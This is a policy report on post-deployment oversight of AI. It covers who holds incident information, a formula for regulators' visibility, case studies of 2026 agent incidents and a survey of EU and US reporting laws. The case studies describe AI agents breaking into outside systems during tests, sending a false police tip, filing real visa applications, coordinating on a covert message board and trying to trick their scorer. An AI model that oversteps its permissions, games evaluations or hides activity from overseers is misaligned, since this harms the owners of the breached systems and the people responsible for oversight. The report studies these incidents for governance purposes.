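# When oversight of deployed AI depends on cooperation from the people being overseen

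## Who knows what once an AI system is in use

In post-deployment oversight of artificial intelligence, public authorities try to track what AI systems do once people are using them. This complements the tests that companies run before release, which cannot cover every use or every way a system will interact with other software and with people. Other industries have long had similar oversight. Airlines report accidents, medical device makers report malfunctions, and an agency uses these reports to order changes or take a product off the market.

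An authority that oversees AI rarely watches the systems itself. Companies keep the logs on their servers, the consequences appear in workplaces and homes, and officials usually learn of trouble from someone who saw it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) describes most information about how AI systems perform after release as privately held and "out of reach of policymakers and the public". The authority therefore depends on the cooperation of the companies and people it oversees for information, and they may stop cooperating if they come to distrust it. Visibility here means the share of relevant events after release that the authority learns of. These events include incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, and near misses, which could have become incidents but did not.

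### The parties and their records

The developer is the company that builds a model and offers it to others; EU law calls it the provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or builds it into its own service. The user is the person who gives the system its tasks. An affected outsider, such as a patient or a job applicant, is affected by the result but doesn't use the system. Information about the system in use reaches the regulator last.

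Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and a hospital adds a button to its patient-record software that sends a nurse's notes to the model and displays its advice. The model suggests too high a dose for a child, and the nurse gives it. The developer has the request, the reply, the time, the hospital's account and any warning from its automatic filters, but no record of whether the nurse followed the advice. The hospital has the drug chart and the child's later readings. The nurse knows what she left out of her notes and why the answer looked right to her. The parents know how the child was a week later, and the regulator has no information yet.

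Sixteen clinics in Kenya are a real example of a similar arrangement. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a button in the record software of Penda Health, a private clinic network. The button sent notes without patients' identities to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned advice to the clinician. Penda's database kept the notes, the follow-up and the full transcript of each consultation. In early 2025, Penda recruited physicians to review 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 and judged that clinicians had carried 67 of these, wholly or partly, into their final notes. Nobody could have identified those 67 using only what OpenAI received and sent back, because the final notes stayed with Penda.

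Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes for patients, so these were near misses at most. Some were also matters of judgement, since one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 cases that the panel classed as major safety concerns. Still, the count exists only because a clinic network gave access to its records and physicians read them months after the consultations.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort such records by what they describe:

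- Model integration and usage information covers which applications contain a model, in which sectors, and how heavily people use it. The host, meaning whoever runs the model on its servers, usually has this. In the invented hospital, it would include the fact that forty other hospitals send requests to the same model.
- Application usage information covers what people do with a particular application, down to the nurse's request and the reply. It usually lies with the company that built the application.
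- Impact and incident information covers what happened to people afterwards, from a single overdose to a slow change in employment. Company logs are a poor guide to it, and someone generally has to go and observe.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still divides post-deployment monitoring along the same lines. The scheme's practical implication is that the different kinds of information need to be combined. A record of an overdose, without the model's reply, does not establish that the model contributed to it, and the reply alone does not establish that anyone was harmed. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, an earlier version of the scheme, observe that even developers and hosts have only partial information. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, stating that no single party can see every sign of harm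 and that, where the effects are diffuse, detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

Who holds which records also depends on how the model reaches its users. OpenAI develops, hosts and packages ChatGPT itself, so it has both of the first two kinds of information. With an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run, the developer may have neither. A cloud company may still act as host, but Stein and colleagues note that individuals could run such models on their own hardware, which would scatter the usage records among many small holders.

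### How an authority comes to hear of an event

The regulator might learn of the child's overdose through voluntary disclosure by the hospital or the developer, or because a law requires one of them to report it. It might also learn from a tip by the parents or the nurse, a journalist's published story, or a researcher or another agency that comes across the case.

Voluntary disclosure is flexible and inexpensive, but Stein and colleagues point out that it depends on goodwill, so the companies that share most may not be typical. It may also bypass the regulator. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises American hospitals to log AI-related safety events internally and to report them, voluntarily and without the hospital's name, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons with others. Under that arrangement, other hospitals might well learn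 of the faulty dose without the regulator hearing of it.

Outside sources of information also depend on the companies, because people tend to take complaints to whoever sold them the product. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems. Of these, 81% had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. If AI users do the same, much of what they notice will reach an authority only when a company passes it on.

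Legal duties to report do bring in reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers acting under legal requirements submit 90% of the reports in the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. But an authority that relies on such a duty still depends on the overseen party to notice the event, classify it as one that the law covers, and send the report.

Even the company that runs the servers can have trouble noticing problems with an AI system. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it studied, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. The incidents were also service faults, which are easier to spot than bad advice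 in fluent prose.

Employees may also tell only their colleagues what they notice. According to *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Swiss physicians who had safety problems with record software preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors rather than the hospital's IT department or its formal reporting system. The nurse in the example may know that the dose was wrong while the hospital, as an organisation, does not.

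The best measurements of the whole chain concern patient harm in American hospitals, not AI. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had clinicians search the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. The office asked the hospitals what they had done about each event and received answers on 266. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals had not entered 49% of these in any incident or surveillance system, and for another 16% the answer was unclear.

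Hospitals missed many of these events because of how staff classified them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, explaining them as known complications or side effects, and found 20% hard to distinguish from the underlying disease. An AI deployer faces the same difficulty in deciding whether the model, the nurse, or the illness caused a bad outcome.

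Hospitals do not always report the harm events they capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events. Federal programme rules or state law required them to report 15 of the 94, and they had reported 5. They had reported one of the eight events reportable to a state, and the other seven included two that contributed to a patient's death. The numbers are small, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" as unreported, which may be unfair to hospitals answering in 2023 about events from 2018. The memo does not portray the hospitals as hiding events, and it partly blames confusion over the rules. For example, one hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

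Other organisations have used leeway in a definition to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notification. Companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

### An accounting identity for visibility

Simple arithmetic puts these steps together. Let d be the chance that the party holding the information notices an event, and r the reporting rate, meaning the share of noticed events that it reports. Let e be the chance that an outsider finds an event that the holder did not report. Out of every 100 events the authority hears of 100·d·r from the holder, and outsiders turn up a fraction e of the remainder, so that

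visible share = d·r + (1 − d·r)·e

Here r combines classifying and sending. Epidemiologists similarly distinguish cases that never reach a doctor from cases that a doctor sees but does not report. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* treats these as separate sources of undercounting that need separate estimates. The formula also simplifies by using one value of e for every unreported event, although outsiders will find a public disaster more easily than a quiet error.

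The hospital figures give rough values for d and r. Hospitals captured 94 of 266 events, so d was about 0.35. They reported 12 of those 94 to an outside body, including the 5 above and 7 that no rule covered. That makes r about 0.13 and the product less than 5%. The true value of r is higher, because HHS OIG could not count reports to the confidential safety organisations that federal law protects. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, through one main channel and at least ten others.

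A hypothetical company's AI system causes 100 events a year, and outsiders find one in ten of those the company does not report. At first the company notices 60% of events and reports 80% of those. Later it grows wary of the regulator and reports only 40% of the events it notices. Later still, it also puts less effort into looking and notices only 40% of events.

| Invented case | d | r | e | Reports from the company | Found by outsiders | Visible in total |
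|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 48 | 5 | 53 |
| Company reports less | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Company also looks less hard | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Reports have fallen by two-thirds, although the number of events has not changed. A regulator that judged safety by counting reports would conclude that safety had greatly improved. To bring visibility in the last row back to 53%, outsiders would have to find about 44% of unreported events instead of 10%.

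The fall in detection (d) is as worrying as the fall in reporting (r), because it leaves so little trace. If a company notices an event and keeps quiet, an investigator might later find its record of the event, but a company that never looked has no such record. Stein and colleagues favour asking companies for statistics on misuse, but they see a risk that having to publish what they detect gives companies a reason to detect less.

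A fall in reports is therefore ambiguous. The regulator in the second row receives 24 reports, but it would also receive 24 if the company were as open as before and events had halved to 50. A regulator with a steady outside source has some means of telling the two situations apart, because outsiders would find about 8 unreported events in the first and about 3 in the second. With numbers this small, though, chance could easily blur the difference.

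A rise in reports misleads in the opposite direction. HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals' systems captured only 14% of harm events. For October 2018 the share was at least 35%, even counting every unclear answer as a harm event the systems missed. Over the same period, by HHS OIG's figures, the proportion of Medicare patients harmed in hospital fell from 27% to 25%. Someone judging by the number of entries in those systems would have concluded that harm had risen sharply, when it had barely changed.

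Counts of AI events are also hard to interpret because reports seldom include how many times people used the system, a problem Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) stress for medical AI in *From model failure to system harm*. Ten reports from a thousand consultations and ten from a million look identical in a database. The host or the deployer has this integration and usage information, so the regulator needs their cooperation to interpret the reports as well as to receive them.

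When a developer runs a model only inside its own company, e is close to zero because there are no outside customers to complain and no patients to fall ill. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), information then leaves the company "only when companies choose to disclose". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models extends serious-incident reporting to models that never reach the market, but the company must still notice the incident and report it. Visibility therefore reduces to d·r, and when reports fall, the regulator has no second set of figures to check them against.

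## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser. Most of the known cases happened while a company was training or testing the agents, so they are little guide to everyday use in a hospital or an office. But they do show how people outside a developer find out what its AI systems have done. Even when a model runs only inside its developer's company, outsiders can detect what it does, because the owner of a system it breaks into may notice.

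### Attacks that the victims noticed

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into part of its production systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had detected the intrusion itself earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools, and had recognised the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but it did not know whose. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by that date, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

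OpenAI was slower to work out what had happened. According to its later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, but neither company made the connection until they compared records. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, also reports that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

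OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and also found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test in which agents were using an internal store of software packages to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

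OpenAI noticed these near misses but did not treat them as reasons to stop, much as hospital staff saw patients deteriorate and attributed it to known complications. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Outsiders know about the alerts only because OpenAI published them.

RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, noticed an attack even faster but took much longer to learn who was behind it. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reconstruct the events from the packages. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, and RubyGems closed registration to new users for four days. Security companies named the campaign but could not work out its purpose, because the packages mostly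 collected public information from British local government websites.

Kitts and colleagues published their attribution on 11 September. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classified the ones they tested as written by AI. Kitts and colleagues could not see the agents' reasoning, which stayed in OpenAI's records, so they could not tell why the agents acted as they did or whether an attempt to steal users' access keys had succeeded. Four days later, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating.

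The attribution also rested partly on an admission by OpenAI. In early September a group including the same three researchers had described agents misusing disused public wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. The programmer Simon Willison finds the resemblance between the two cases the most convincing evidence for the RubyGems attribution. His blog post *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as the researchers' report, gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence towards RubyGems. Either the company still could not find the attack in its logs, or it had found it and decided not to tell anyone. The first would be a failure of detection (d) and the second a failure of reporting (r), but RubyGems could not tell which had occurred.

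### Incidents that surfaced in the developer's records

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the aftermath using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

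Agency staff found the developer's email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity officials, who were responsible for dealing with such events, did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

The public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the next day that the agent had accessed non-public as well as public files. OpenAI's email to the agency had mentioned no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

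Accounts of the Medicare case give two delays, both correct, because they count from different events. Services Australia learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, which was about a month after OpenAI discovered it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. These limits assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date. Fischer and Presta note that the company has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

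OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), begins its account of how the company learned of the Medicare breach with the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that one victim's detection of an incident prompted OpenAI to search for others. Without Hugging Face's security team, the Medicare breach might have remained undiscovered in OpenAI's logs.

In October, Anthropic disclosed two incidents that left even less for an outsider to notice. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that one of those pages was on a site where the public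 can submit tips about unsolved killings, and that the model posed as someone who might know about the case.

The police had the evidence, a false tip, from the first day, but it looked like any other message from a stranger. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. When the police made the case public on 9 October, they criticised a delay of about two months. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time. It told the police perhaps a week or two after finding the tip, and a shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only that interval.

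The other October disclosure concerned visa applications. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and nineteen in August according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Anthropic had presumably either missed the May application or failed to fix its cause, since nineteen more followed.

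Anthropic had already disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In each, Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company analysed the four incidents together in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

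### Cases involving journalists and government testers

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test run by an outside lab. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The newspaper evidently had another source, and the lab was also in a position to know. Meta also confirmed a break-in by one of its models, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). British government testers reported another incident involving a Claude model, separate from the four that Anthropic analysed.

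### Dates and delays

The first table lists the known dates, with a dash where a date is missing. In the Medicare, visa and police cases, the affected party was itself a public authority.

| Case | First known to notice | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wikis (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | From 11 May | – | – | – | Early September |
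| RubyGems (OpenAI, according to researchers) | RubyGems | 11–12 May | – | – | – | 12 May as an attack; 11 September as OpenAI's |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Anthropic | May and August | – | – | – | October |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (Services Australia); about 19 September (AI and cybersecurity officials) | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; 21 July naming OpenAI |
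| False police tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | 18 July | Late September | Early October | Early October | 9 October |
| Break-ins by Claude (Anthropic) | – | – | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September |
| Break-in by Meta's model | – | – | – | – | – | August |
| Break-ins by Gemini (Google) | – | – | – | – | – | Nearly two months after the event |

OpenAI also notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but the table does not include the date. The second table gives the delays, counted from the first day of each event, for cases with enough dates to calculate them.

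| Case | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days | 5 days (by the victim); 10 days (by OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | 96 days |
| False police tip | About 10 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | About 11 weeks | 83 days |
| RubyGems | – | – | – | 1 day (the attack); 123 days (the link to OpenAI) |

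The Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks became public within days because they disrupted or damaged something that a security team was watching. The Medicare breach and the police tip took about three months to become public. In both cases the developer needed weeks to find the event in its own records, so the authority would not have known for most of the summer even if the developer had reported each event as soon as it found it. RubyGems knew about the attack the next day but waited four months to learn that an AI developer may have caused it.

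### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outside researchers examine one of these incidents. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

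The two organisations agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July.

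METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. It worked from records that OpenAI supplied. At first these included only about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

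The researchers tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions online, but METR, an outside group reading OpenAI's records, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

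The agreed scope left out much of what a regulator would want to know. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had conducted its investigation. The scope also excluded the episodes in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The seven questions did not cover why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

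OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It let METR publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

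The researchers also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR has no legal power to demand records, so it could have lost access to the next incident if its investigation had angered OpenAI. Although METR was an outside source of information, it depended on cooperation almost as much as a regulator does.

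Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. The reviewers caught these agents making errors and suspected them of describing the attackers too charitably. They found no case of the agents lying but could not rule it out.

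### How many cases would be known without the developers

Suppose that the developers had said nothing and refused to answer questions. The public would probably still know about four of the nine cases in the first table:

- Hugging Face had announced the attack as the work of an AI system, and its investigators had the name of an OpenAI server.
- Outside researchers had found the wiki activity.
- Outside researchers had also traced the RubyGems attack, although their case against OpenAI would have been weaker without its admission about the wikis.
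- *The Wall Street Journal* had learned enough about Gemini to ask Google for comment.

The Medicare breach, the visa applications and the police tip would very likely have remained unknown if the developers had not disclosed them. The Australian agency learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email. In the visa and police cases, which both involved Anthropic, the authorities had the evidence but no reason to think that a machine had produced it. It is unclear whether the break-ins by Claude and by Meta's model would have come to light, since the organisations affected might have noticed them on their own. The incident that British government testers reported would be public without the developer's help.

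The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, gave a similar account on 18 September, while several of these cases were still emerging. Its policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* attributes public knowledge of recent incidents to independent research and to disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. In the Gemini case, journalists were also a source. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, and GovAI takes it as a sign of important gaps that none of the incidents were discovered through them.

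That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because a regulator may keep the reports it receives confidential. OpenAI, for example, notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but by then the victim had reported it to law enforcement or was about to. No regulator was the first to find an incident in any of the cases where the discoverer is known.

The table leaves out every incident that nobody found or reported, so the count of four in nine is not an estimate of how often outsiders catch AI incidents. After the RubyGems report, Willison asked how many more were waiting to be discovered. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies in an earlier report on frontier risks.

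The missing cases are probably less conspicuous than the known ones, since an agent that floods a website with packages attracts attention and one that fills in a single form may not. If quiet incidents are common, the share that would come to light without the developer is well below four in nine. The table also can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI has four rows and Anthropic has three, but both searched their records and published some of what they found. A developer that never looked would have no rows unless an outsider caught its agents.

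The delays in the table are also likely to be too short, because the table contains only incidents that have already surfaced. An attack in mid-August that took as long to trace as the one on RubyGems would not come to light until mid-December.

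## What reporting laws require and what they leave to the company

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already required companies to report certain AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add similar duties at the start of 2027. Under all of these laws, the company is the first to decide whether a reportable event has happened, and it usually holds the records anyone else would need to check that decision.

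In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, the EU and China. California joined them when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Claims that only the EU requires AI incident reporting are therefore wrong.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
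| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
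| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A state agency | January 2027 |

### EU duties for the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this class includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The provision, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets no reporting deadline in days.

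Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A developer whose agent has damaged someone's servers must therefore decide for itself whether the damage was serious.

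Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

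That filing concerned one of the disused wikis that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay unless they know when it became aware and when it filed.

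Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that the Commission can also fine them for incomplete information. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and, according to act legal, made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, GovAI points out that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation after a report nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

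### High-risk systems and the organisations that use them

The AI Act has a longer chain of duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose patients. The provider here is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may not be the one that built the underlying model. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how the system performs in use, partly with data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor it too. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

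Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or reasonably likely caused, the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that would spoil a later evaluation of the causes.

In the invented hospital, where a nurse followed a model's advice and gave a child too high a dose, this chain would begin with the nurse, who would have to recognise the overdose. The hospital would then have to identify it as a serious incident, and the provider would have to connect it to the model's advice. The nurse's part in the decision would not remove the duty to report. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly,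 through a human decision. One of its examples is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads to the wrong treatment.

The provider would still need the hospital's records to see that the nurse had followed the advice, and it might never hear of the case if staff thought the child got worse because of the illness. For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 also leaves most incidents to the EU's older rules on reporting device failures.

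The draft guidance, summarised in A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), is narrower on fundamental rights and would make an infringement reportable only if it were significant and large in scale. An employer whose software wrongly rejected one applicant would probably have nothing to report, and a pattern of such rejections might be visible only to someone who compared many employers.

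Providers that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Latham & Watkins add that authorities can restrict or withdraw the product, and that affected users may bring civil claims. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

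### State laws in the United States

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. California can fine developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

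The New York and Illinois laws shorten the deadline but define a critical safety incident in the same way as SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
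- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

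Only the last category covers an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would hear of a catastrophe anyway, so they learn little from a law that mostly covers catastrophes. They also criticize the deception category because a developer has to report only after establishing that the model deceived it and that the risk has risen, although a major purpose of reporting is to find such things out.

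*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies claim. The checking is weak for incidents because, as Arnold and Llerena note, the state laws ask for little more than the date and a short summary. Officials would not learn from such a summary how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether staff had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate. They also criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI, since federal officials are often better able to act on that information.

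California has begun to reconsider its threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### Federal rules and voluntary practices

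No US federal law requires developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower duties that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors. Every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. An agent that evades its developer's controls in a test, without stealing data or costing investors money, may fall outside all of these rules. One bill before Congress would require companies to report attempts by AI to evade human oversight, but it had not passed by December 2026.

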